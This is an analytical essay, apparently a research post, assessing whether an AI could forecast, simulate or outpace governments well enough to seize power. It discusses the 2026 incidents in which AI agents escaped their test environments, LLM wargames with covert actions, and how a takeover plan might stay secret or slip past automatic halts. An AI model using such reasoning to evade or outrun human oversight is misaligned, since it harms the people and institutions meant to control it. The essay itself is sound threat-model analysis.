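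The organisational model, in which agencies follow established routines, gives the best reason to expect governments to be predictable. Soviet crews built missile sites in Cuba with much the same layout as those at home and little camouflage, although the operation was meant to be secret. American analysts could recognise the sites in photographs because they knew the routine. Laws also limit what an agency can do, since it usually has to use the powers it already has. A response that needs several agencies or countries to agree will usually take time.

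An AI could know these procedures better than any single official. It could read every published statute, court ruling and emergency plan, and compare them with how agencies have behaved. But plans for the most serious emergencies are often secret, and officials sometimes ignore the published ones.

Bargaining among officials is much harder to forecast than the procedures they follow. In the first days of the Cuban missile crisis, many of President Kennedy's advisers favoured an air strike. Over about a week of argument, he and most of them moved towards a naval blockade. A forecaster who understood American procedures perfectly would still have had to guess who would persuade whom.

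### Missing precedents and people who react

The Cuban missile crisis also shows how precedent can mislead. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, recalls that the United States stopped flying spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the danger. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the island had no offensive missiles, since the Soviet Union had never placed any abroad in that way. Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, thinks an AI system trained on historical data would be prone to the same error.

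He is also doubtful because the data a forecaster most needs may be secret, false or never collected, and because people, unlike the weather, react to predictions and to one another. A government that expects a certain move can prepare for it and perhaps prevent it. Conversely, if an attack seems too risky for anyone to try, people may not guard against it, which makes it less risky.

Some of Brenner's examples weaken his conclusion. In 1973 Israel's head of military intelligence was certain that Egypt wouldn't cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. Better forecasters could have avoided both mistakes. An AI that took the evidence more seriously than its opponents did would have an advantage, even if it couldn't predict everything.

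In a working paper summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues more broadly that AI can't predict many social and political outcomes because nobody could collect enough data about all the influences on them. In his main example, 160 research teams used machine learning and years of detailed records to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents. Their models did only slightly better than chance.

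That result matters more for predicting a president than a ministry. An illness or a chance meeting can change the course of one person's life, while a ministry has deadlines, budgets and thousands of staff whose individual surprises partly cancel out. Sunstein allows that a powerful AI with enough data might give an accurate range of probabilities for a complex outcome, though he expects some ranges to stay too wide to be useful.

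Forecasters seem to have special trouble with unprecedented events. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem that year at only 5 per cent. In November, a proof found with AI settled one of these famous mathematical problems, which carry million-dollar prizes: the Riemann hypothesis.

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving language models recent news improved their forecasts on some subjects and worsened them on others. Models sometimes put too much weight on rumours or on the latest report, and both would be plentiful in a crisis.

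### How governments met COVID-19

In early 2020, many governments faced the new threat of COVID-19 within a few weeks of one another. They had much the same scientific information but responded very differently.

| Government | First confirmed case | Early response |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 20 January | Mass testing and contact tracing; no national lockdown |
| Taiwan | 21 January | Had screened arrivals from Wuhan since 31 December; no national lockdown in 2020 |
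| Italy | 30 January | Announced a national lockdown on 9 March |
| Sweden | 31 January | Limited gatherings from 12 March but relied largely on voluntary advice |
| United Kingdom | 31 January | Announced a national lockdown on 23 March |
| New Zealand | 28 February | Closed its border to most foreigners on 19 March and locked down on 25 March |

Expert assessments made before the COVID-19 pandemic were a poor guide to how well governments would respond. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second for preparedness, but both were slow to contain the virus. South Korea, ranked ninth, and New Zealand, ranked thirty-fifth, contained it faster.

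A forecaster who looked at procedures would have predicted some responses to COVID-19 better. South Korea had changed its rules for approving tests after an outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015, and authorised a commercial test on 4 February 2020. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out a test with a faulty component, while regulations kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until 29 February. A forecaster who knew both countries' rules could have expected South Korea to test faster, though probably not that the American test would fail.

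Sweden's response to COVID-19 would have been easy to explain afterwards whether or not it locked down. Its mild response can look inevitable because its public health agency is unusually independent and its constitution makes no provision for a peacetime state of emergency. If it had locked down, people could have explained that just as readily by pointing to neighbouring Denmark and Norway, which did.

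The timing of government action was even harder to predict. On 12 March 2020 the British government was asking people with symptoms to stay at home for seven days. Eleven days later it told nearly everyone to stay at home, so a forecast based on its stated policy would have been wrong within two weeks.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments became easier to predict once others had acted. Before China sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, on 23 January 2020, few people would have expected democracies to confine whole populations. After Italy imposed a national lockdown, Spain, France and the United Kingdom followed within two weeks. The first response to a new kind of crisis may therefore be the hardest to foresee, and it can make similar responses by other governments more likely.

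### Official responses to the 2026 AI incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents left their test environments at two companies and broke into other organisations' systems. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

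The European response followed a largely predictable path. On 2 August, a date the law had fixed in advance, the EU's AI Office gained powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies handed over some documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 9 October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models and covered, among other things, whether those models ran in environments they couldn't break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating the two companies.

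By 6 December, according to Stanciuc, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could begin that month or in January, and could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. The AI Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Someone who knew the Act well could have predicted the request for information, but not how the Commission would settle a legal question that had never come up.

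The American response was harder to foresee in detail. On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The timing alone doesn't show that the incidents caused the accord. A day later, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating both companies. On 15 October, *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the FTC had subpoenaed them. On 3 December, the White House announced that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

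A forecaster in July might well have guessed that American officials would demand documents and seek promises from the companies. It would have been much harder to guess that the FTC, a consumer protection agency, would demand the documents, even though it already had the power to do so.

These responses took months, but an AI would be unwise to expect the same delay if it tried to take power. The companies involved had reported the incidents themselves, and officials had no reason to think the agents were still at large. Officials who believed an AI was trying to take control might act more like governments did in March 2020, when measures that had seemed unthinkable became law within days.

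### Exact predictions and bounds

Predicting a response exactly requires knowing who will act, when and how, while bounding it requires knowing only that nobody will act before a certain date, or with more than a certain force. In July 2026, someone with no idea what the EU would eventually do about OpenAI could still have been fairly sure that it wouldn't fine the company within a month.

The argument from chaos is already a strong reason to doubt takeover plans that need exact predictions, and Brenner and Sunstein give further reasons. But most plans could work with only a bound on what governments might do. An AI whose position no longer depended on what officials did next week wouldn't need to predict their actions, but it would need to know that its position was secure and that they couldn't undo its gains in time.

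It is easier to put an upper limit on how quickly and forcefully an institution will respond than to predict its exact response, but a takeover plan needs a limit that holds for everyone who might respond. Suppose 20 institutions could each stop a plan, and each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so in time. If they act independently, the chance that none of them stops it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. For the plan to have a 90 per cent chance of getting past all 20, each institution's chance of stopping it would have to be no more than about 0.5 per cent.

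A figure that low would be very hard to establish from experience. If something has never happened in n comparable cases, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its probability is below about 3/n. Showing that the probability is below 0.5 per cent would therefore take about 600 cases in which it didn't happen, and an unprecedented crisis has no comparable cases.

A planner can sometimes predict what an institution will do better from causes than from statistics. For example, an agency with no technical staff and no legal authority over a company is unlikely to shut down the company's computers tomorrow. But laws and staffing can change in an emergency, and institutions influence each other. If they tend to copy each other, as governments did during COVID-19, the chance that none of them acts may be higher than if each decided independently, but a planner that provokes one may soon face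 the others too.

So the unpredictability of governments is a serious obstacle even to a plan that only requires knowing the limits of what they might do, unless the AI already has such an advantage that their fastest response would come too late. In that case, how fast institutions can act compared with the AI matters more than how well the AI can predict their choices.

### A forecasting test that would separate the two

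*No Note Is an Island* (2026) is a small example of a better test. It asked language models and 12 people to predict the effects of five policy changes on a crowdsourced fact-checking system on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Everyone saw the same data from before each change and said whether various kinds of activity would rise, fall or stay about the same. It judged the answers against an estimate of what would have happened without the change. The 40 questions involved only five changes, so they provide much less evidence than 40 separate events would.

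A larger version could cover 100 crises, each of a kind new to the institution facing it, such as a city's first cyberattack on its water company. As soon as each crisis began, an AI and a team of experienced officials would submit sealed forecasts, giving the most likely response and a date before which they were 99 per cent sure no forceful action would come. A simple rule based on past response times would provide a comparison.

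If the AI's bounds were sound, officials would act before the date it gave in about one crisis in 100. If they did so in five or ten crises in 100, a plan that relied on those bounds would be far riskier than the AI estimated. If the AI predicted officials' responses no more accurately than the simple rule did, but almost never gave a date that was too late, the sceptics would be right about exact prediction but wrong about bounds.

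This would still not test how well forecasters predict responses to their own moves. Researchers could study that safely by sending public agencies different versions of a harmless request, such as one for official records, and randomly assigning the versions. The forecasters would predict beforehand how much each change in wording would affect the reply. An AI that did well on the crises but badly on the requests would be able to predict what governments do but not steer them.

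## Whether simulated institutions could serve as a rehearsal ground

Self-play works in games because a program that loses can start again at once. Nobody can restart a government, but an AI could build an imitation of one, with language models playing the ministers, regulators, companies and voters, and test its plans on the imitation thousands of times. If the imitation were accurate enough, the AI would get practice that politics doesn't normally allow. It could also practise without alerting anybody.

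Researchers already build such simulations, mostly to study public opinion and test policies. Whether an AI could use one to prepare for a takeover depends on how well a plan that beats simulated people would work against real ones.

### How researchers build simulated people and groups

The simplest simulated person is a persona. A researcher tells a language model to answer as, say, a 54-year-old conservative woman from Ohio, then asks it a survey question. More detailed versions add the transcript of an interview with a particular person.

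In a group, each simulated person also needs a memory. *Generative Agents* (2023) gave the inhabitants of a simulated town a "memory stream", a record of their experiences that they used to make plans and react to one another. To evaluate the design, 100 people compared how believable the characters' answers were under different versions of the software. Believability is a low standard for a planner, because a character can be believable without acting as real people would.

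Later simulations are much larger. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) lists several, including a model of countries' diplomatic positions and a test of universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 simulated people. *SocioVerse2* (2026) uses language models to play the core users of a simulated social network and simple rules to govern everyone else.

A simulated institution needs people and also rules for who may speak to whom, who acts first and how votes become a decision. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) kept the simulated people and their payoffs the same and changed only rules of this kind. Outcomes shifted about as much as they do between very different families of models. An AI that imitated every member of a cabinet perfectly could therefore still mispredict the cabinet's decision if it misunderstood how the meetings work.

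### What interviews with 1,052 people added

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared simulated people with the real individuals they represented. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered surveys, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys and games so the researchers could see how consistent each person's responses were.

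In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered as each participant, using different amounts of information about them. The table gives the results for 150 questions from a large American social survey.

| Method of predicting a person's answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the group's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
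| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Basic facts about people hardly helped the model tell them apart, but the interviews helped a lot. *Conditional Endorsement* explains that the often-cited figure of 85 per cent accuracy, from an earlier result in this research, means the simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants were at repeating their own answers.

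A planner might not need a full interview. When the researchers randomly removed four-fifths of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. An AI might therefore learn a good deal about an official from speeches, memoirs and emails, although politicians are probably less candid in public than these participants were in private.

The economic games are more relevant to strategy because the players had something to gain or lose. Here the interviews didn't help. The simulations predicted individual choices about as well as guessing the group average every time. They also acted more like people who care only about their earnings than the real players did. An AI that rehearsed a bribe or a threat on such simulations might overestimate how readily real people respond to incentives.

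Simulated people were also too much alike. Their survey answers varied 70 per cent as much as real people's when the model knew only basic facts, and 87 per cent as much when it had interviews and surveys. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) argues that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how odd people are. The survey results partly support this argument. Odd people matter to a planner because a single stubborn official can ruin a plan.

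In the experiments, the simulations ranked effects well but estimated their size poorly. With interviews and surveys, they exaggerated effects by a median factor of 4.9, though the simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.92. That correlation is encouraging for a planner who only needs to know which of several approaches works best, but it comes from just five experiments, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99.

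Simulations of whole populations are also fairly good at predicting the direction of differences between groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a model that runs on a laptop and was right about direction 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model that used demographic data. However, those tests used the same families of surveys as the model's training. It was less accurate than Claude Opus 5.5 on new questions, and a takeover would raise questions that no survey has covered.

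### Nuclear crises between models

Wargames test whether models can act as governments under pressure. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The 21 games ran for 329 turns in total, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions on a ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The more aggressive side usually gained territory. Payne scored each action from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. Occasionally, an "accident" made an action more extreme than the model had chosen,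 and only that model knew it was an accident.

Claude won all six of its open-ended games against the other models but only two of its six games with deadlines. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with deadlines. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

The next table shows how well each model predicted its opponents' actions across the tournament.

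| Model | Average error (points) | Predictions within 50 points | Predictions at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

Claude's average error is slightly smaller than the gap between a major conventional operation, at 80 points, and nuclear posturing, at 175, which makes its predictions useful for routine turns. The worst errors came when a deadline approached and an opponent abandoned its earlier habits. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. Gemini predicted a conventional mobilisation because GPT-5.2's threats had usually been empty, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out war. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's own account of the study, presents this as its main example of a disastrous prediction.

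No model ever made a concession, although the ladder offered eight, ranging from minimal to complete surrender. Real leaders sometimes back down, as Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba. An AI that rehearsed against these models would learn that threats almost never work, which could be badly wrong for a human opponent.

The models may have refused to concede because of how Payne set up the game. His briefings warned, for example, that backing down would make allies defect. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a similar crisis in which the players set their own goals and could make any move they liked. The two sides found ways to avoid war, even after one of them received new nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when one side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times.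 The earlier *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) had suggested that escalation was common to all models, because all five it tested escalated, in patterns that were hard to predict.

A simpler experiment in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) measures how much the rules matter. In each round, the players either attack or do nothing, and the game ends when anyone attacks. Chupilkin ran 80 games under each of four sets of rules, using four models. War broke out in 65 per cent of games between two players who didn't know how long the game would last. Adding a third player raised this to 81.3 per cent, and telling two players that there would be exactly ten rounds raised it to 100 per cent. Letting two players exchange messages lowered it to 42.5 per cent. Theories of conflict predict the direction of these shifts, but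 Chupilkin warns against assuming that states would behave the same way. A planner that overlooked a private channel between two governments could get a very misleading answer from its rehearsal.

### How the models compare with human players

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a simulated crisis. The 214 experts worked in 48 teams, which advised an American president during a confrontation with China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models simulated teams facing the same choices. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. This was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were no closer to the experts.

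The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing all of them as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the teams did. A simulation like that would be nearly useless for predicting how a change of minister would affect a government. These models are now old, though, and the interview study suggests that recent ones can tell individuals apart when they have enough information.

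*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with students who had taken part in four crisis exercises. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to 16 to 33 per cent. This was hardly better than chance, because each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

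Part of this fall may be an artefact of which scenarios had a second round. Agreement was highest in a wildfire exercise that had only one round, so the second-round figures come entirely from harder scenarios. The students were also not experienced officials, and a different group of students might not have agreed with them either. Still, we should expect agreement to drop over time, because each wrong guess about a response takes the simulation further from what would really happen.

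A planner can partly get around this by rehearsing many possible responses and choosing a plan that works against most of them. The real response then only has to be among those rehearsed, which is much easier than predicting it exactly. This works less well if the simulated officials are too similar or never consider conceding. The models' explanations in this study also focused mainly on cooperation and stability, with little of the scheming found in Payne's games, so the choice of exercise can determine which responses a planner sees.

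### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A researcher estimating a population's average opinion can tolerate many simulator errors, because those that are too high tend to offset those that are too low. But a planner picks the plan that the simulator scores highest, which may be either good or overrated. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to find one that the simulator badly overrates.

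Suppose a planner tests 1,000 plans whose true values follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simulator adds an independent error to each value, also normal, with standard deviation s. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²). The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan's average score is

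3.24 × √(1 + s²).

Only a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of that score reflects the plan's real quality, and the rest is luck. The winner's true value is therefore, on average,

3.24 / √(1 + s²).

| Standard deviation of the simulator's error | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 1.0 |

As a simulator's error grows, the plan that scores highest in it tends to have a higher score but a lower actual value. A planner that knew the size of the error could discount the score, but it would still have the same plan. Searching through more plans helps surprisingly little. With an error of 3, the highest-scoring of a million plans would be worth about 1.5, less than the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans with an error of 1.

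The winner's true value also equals 3.24 times the correlation between the simulator's scores and reality. If the 0.92 correlation from the five experiments held for political plans, the winner would be worth about 3.0, but with a correlation of 0.2 it would be worth about 0.6.

Repeating the simulation removes only the errors that vary between runs. If a language model wrongly predicts that a finance ministry will always back down, it will make the same mistake in every run. The planner's search will also tend to find and exploit such mistakes, much as KataGo's attackers found positions that the Go program misjudged. The calculation is probably too favorable to the planner, because a simulator's errors are likely to be largest for strange plans that nobody has tried, such as a plan for taking over.

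A plan worth 1.0 is still better than an average one. For a company choosing between advertisements, even a poor simulator could be worth using, since a bad choice costs little and there will be other campaigns. For an AI with a single chance to seize power, a poor simulator could be worse than none, because the AI might act on a score of 10.2 when it should have waited.

### Correcting the simulator with small trials

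The best reply is that the planner could check its simulator against reality as it went along. It might negotiate some minor contracts, compare the results with its predictions and adjust the simulator. Some errors would be easy to fix this way. If the simulator exaggerated every effect about fivefold, the planner would notice after a few trials and could divide its predictions by five.

Trials can also make up for a poor simulator. Suppose the error is 3 and the planner tries out the 20 highest-scoring plans in reality, learning the exact value of each. The best of them would be worth about 2.5, compared with 1.0 for the plan with the top score. But the best of 20 plans picked at random would be worth about 1.9, so most of the benefit would come from the trials rather than the simulator.

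Real trials make secrecy a problem again, however, because each one gives somebody another chance to notice. An AI in wide commercial use could avoid some of this risk by learning from its ordinary work, which might include thousands of harmless dealings with officials and companies.

It is harder to learn about emergencies from ordinary dealings. Gemini had 18 turns of real experience with GPT-5.2 and still misread it on the nineteenth, because GPT-5.2 behaved differently as the deadline approached. An official who approves routine contracts predictably may act quite differently once she believes an AI is trying to take control, and no small trial can recreate that belief without causing alarm.

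Small trials could therefore make a simulator quite good for the early part of a takeover, when an AI would be earning money, winning trust and dealing with regulators on ordinary business. They would help much less with an open bid for power.

### Evidence that rehearsal carries over

Comparing simulations with history is a sensible first test of their accuracy. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, compares the models' actions with how governments behaved in real territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. *SocioVerse2* similarly checks that its simulations reproduce known patterns before using them for forecasts. However, *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that simulated people may just repeat what the model remembers about past events from its training. A good match with a famous crisis is therefore weak evidence that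 a simulation is accurate, and testers should use events that happened after the model's training ended.

Even a simulation that matches real events may not show whether a plan would work. In many wargames, a language model also acts as referee. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that the model's words determine both what the players attempt and what happens. A plan could succeed in such a game merely because it sounds convincing to the referee. Matlin argues that nobody should use these games to guide policy or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit.

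A better experiment would have an AI rehearse and then face real people. Two copies of the same AI would receive the same briefing for a negotiation or crisis exercise. One would practise against simulated versions of the opposing team, while the other would use the same computing power to think the problem through. Each would then play once against a randomly assigned team of experienced officials, and human referees would decide the results. Repeating this for 100 exercises per copy would give a roughly 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement in the win rate from 50 to 70 per cent.

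The rehearsing copy should also record a prediction of its results beforehand. If it predicted that it would win nearly every exercise but did no better than the other copy, it would have been exploiting flaws in its simulator. If it did better in ordinary negotiations but not in unfamiliar crises, that would suggest rehearsal helps an AI gather resources but not survive the reaction to a bid for power. A large advantage in the unfamiliar crises would be strong evidence that an AI can improve at politics without practising on a real government.

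Researchers could also run an easier check without human players. They could have the AI choose its best plan against officials played by one language model, then test that plan against officials played by several others. If the plan worked only against the first model, they would have little reason to expect it to work against people.

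## Whether faster decisions can replace foresight

An AI that can't predict officials, or rehearse reliably against them, might still beat them by acting and correcting itself faster than they can respond. A driver can follow an unfamiliar road without a map because she keeps looking ahead and adjusting the wheel, but she would need a very good map if she could open her eyes only once every ten seconds.

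Suppose an actor's estimate of a situation contains an error that doubles every three days. If the actor checks the situation every ten days, the error grows tenfold between checks. If it checks every three days, the error only doubles, so it could start with an estimate five times less accurate and still do no worse. Better forecasting helps much less, because even an estimate 1,000 times more accurate would stay useful for only about 30 extra days.

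An actor can correct its mistakes only if it sees the result of one move before making the next. An AI can find out within seconds whether a payment went through, but it has to wait to see how a ministry reacts. If it makes three moves in the meantime, all three may rest on the same mistake about the ministry.

Extra moves might also decide a contest before the opponent can reply. A beginner at chess who could move twice for each of a champion's moves would probably win. Outside chess, however, the opponent may be able to undo the result.

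### Boyd's loop and the evidence for it

The best-known theory of speed in conflict comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. He held that everyone in a conflict repeats four steps: observing what is happening, orienting (working out what it means), deciding and acting. Military writers call this cycle the OODA loop.

Boyd's lecture slides, published by Air University as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, advise commanders to work at a faster tempo than their adversary, or to "get inside" its loop. Commanders should shorten their own cycle and lengthen the adversary's, for example by distorting what it observes. The adversary then can't keep up with events, and it both overreacts and underreacts. Kratman's *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles* quotes and disputes a US Marine Corps manual, which adds that the faster side's advantage grows with every cycle. INFORMS's *OODA Loop* (2010)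 warns that people often reduce Boyd's ideas to the claim that the shorter loop always wins.

Boyd valued speed mainly because it confuses the enemy, rather than because it helps correct one's own mistakes. Confusion would help an AI in an open conflict but could hurt it before then, because officials who notice rapid, menacing activity they don't understand may decide to switch systems off.

The most famous evidence for Boyd's OODA loop has not held up well. In Korea, the Soviet-built MiG-15 could climb and accelerate better than the American F-86 Sabre, yet the Americans claimed ten victories for every Sabre lost. Boyd attributed this to the Sabre's bubble canopy, which let pilots see more, and its hydraulic controls, which let them change manoeuvres faster. In *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, the military historian Robinson says he once accepted the ten-to-one ratio but now regards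 it as wartime propaganda. Later estimates range from about 8.2 to 1 down to 1.1 to 1.

One of those estimates puts the ratio at 1.4 to 1 against two elite Soviet divisions but about 9 to 1 against other MiG pilots. Both groups flew the MiG-15, so training and experience can explain the gap, but the Sabre's canopy and controls can't. Some MiGs also crashed because a design flaw sent them into a spin, and American pilots ambushed others during takeoff or landing. Boyd said the idea had come from test flights of two later aircraft, so it doesn't depend entirely on evidence from Korea. Robinson still considers the loop useful, though too narrow to explain who won.

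He also describes a rival cycle from Erich Hartmann, the German pilot with the most victories in history. Hartmann's steps were to see, decide, attack and break away, and were meant to avoid dogfights. A pilot who chooses his moment well has less need to out-turn his opponent.

Military scholars also question how far a theory of dogfights applies to whole wars. Cavanaugh (2021), in *The Weakness of OODA*, calls the loop a good idea that people apply too liberally, because speed in battle is only one part of strategy. Insurgents often try to prolong a war, hoping that a stronger enemy will tire of it. The evidence supports Boyd best in short encounters where each side responds directly to the other, and a struggle with a government would include few such encounters.

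### A ten-day cycle

An actor that takes ten days to respond to a change might spend seven days thinking and three waiting for people to answer, shipments to arrive or physical tests to finish. If it thought 1,000 times faster, the seven days would shrink to about ten minutes, but the three days of waiting would remain. It would then respond about 3.3 times faster overall (10 / 3.007).

In a purely digital contest, nearly all of the cycle can shrink. The table compares the first actor with a second whose cycle also starts at ten days but includes only ten minutes of waiting.

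| Speed of thinking | Cycle with three days of waiting | Cycle with ten minutes of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 3.7 days (2.7 times faster overall) | 24 hours (10 times) |
| 1,000 times faster | 3 days (3.3 times) | 24 minutes (590 times) |
| 1,000,000 times faster | 3 days (3.3 times) | 10 minutes (1,400 times) |

A thousandfold speedup in thinking is realistic for some tasks. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* mentions a US Navy AI program that reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes, a 960-fold speedup. Faster planning does not shorten the time a submarine takes to cross an ocean.

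Once thinking takes only minutes, an actor gains far more by shortening the wait than by thinking even faster. Cutting the wait from three days to a day and a half would double the overall speedup, to about 6.6 times. An AI might manage this by stocking supplies in advance or by hiring people who already have the authority to act. Working on hundreds of projects at once would let it do more in total, but it would still have to wait three days to find out whether any one step had worked.

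Even a 3.3-fold gain could matter against a government. In March 2020, the British government took 11 days to move from mild advice to a lockdown. In that time, an actor with a three-day cycle could have observed, decided and acted three times.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets offer a well-documented case of a contest at machine speed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when investors were already nervous about European government debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the company's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash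 crash, say regulators* reports that the same company had spread an earlier sale of similar size over five hours, partly by hand.

High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them. As other buyers held back, these programs traded the same contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Heavy trading usually suggests that there are plenty of buyers, but here it came mostly from this reselling. It still made the fund's program sell faster, because that program's rule was to sell about 90 contracts for every 1,000 traded in the previous minute.

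The futures fell about 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, including 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. Nobody could have worked out what was happening and stepped in during those 15 seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days, so the crash didn't depend on a fault in the traders' programs. An earlier version of their paper concluded that the fast traders had made the crash worse but had not triggered it.

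At 28 seconds past 2.45 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds because the next trades would have pushed the price outside a preset range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction. Prices steadied at once, and by 3.08 p.m. they were nearly back to where they had been before the fall.

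Five seconds is too short for a committee to meet, or even for one person to read a report. People's only part in stopping the fall was writing the rule beforehand.

Individual shares had no such safeguard, and many kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Some trading firms' systems shut down automatically, and their staff had to check whether the prices were errors or signs of a disaster they hadn't heard about. With so many firms holding back, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades. A pause seems to work much better when it applies to everyone than when each firm stops alone while trading continues.

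We can't be sure that the five-second halt caused the recovery, because the selling might have been about to end anyway. American regulators thought the halt had helped. They and the exchanges soon introduced five-minute trading halts for individual shares whose prices moved 10 per cent within five minutes. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes a newer rule that pauses trading in share-index futures for two minutes if their prices move more than 3.5 per cent within an hour overnight.

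The crash shows that requiring people to approve each decision a fast system makes may not work, because the damage can be over before they understand it. But even the fastest programs could not trade on the exchange while it was closed, and the exchanges could cancel some of their trades hours later. Slow institutions can overcome a large disadvantage in speed if they control a system the faster side depends on. Governments might be able to do something similar by suspending a payment system or disconnecting a data centre.

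A takeover would be harder to halt than a market. The exchange knew where all the trading was happening, while an AI might be running on computers that nobody suspected. The price also gave the exchange a clear sign of danger, but an AI that spent months winning allies and gathering money might never do anything sudden enough to set off an automatic halt.

### When acting sooner makes things worse

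A fast actor may commit itself too early. Allen Ward, Jeffrey Liker and colleagues found in *The Second Toyota Paradox* (1995) that Toyota kept several designs for a car open longer than its competitors did and still finished sooner, because its engineers seldom had to reverse a decision. In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, warns of a related danger in military AI, that commanders can lose a choice without noticing. If a system searches thousands of images and shows a commander one "best" target, the commander never sees the alternatives.

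An opponent can also manipulate a side that reacts quickly. Talbert cites reports of Chinese army exercises in which decoys drew strikes away from real weapons. If an AI responded within seconds to every sign of a government's intentions, the government could easily mislead it with false signs.

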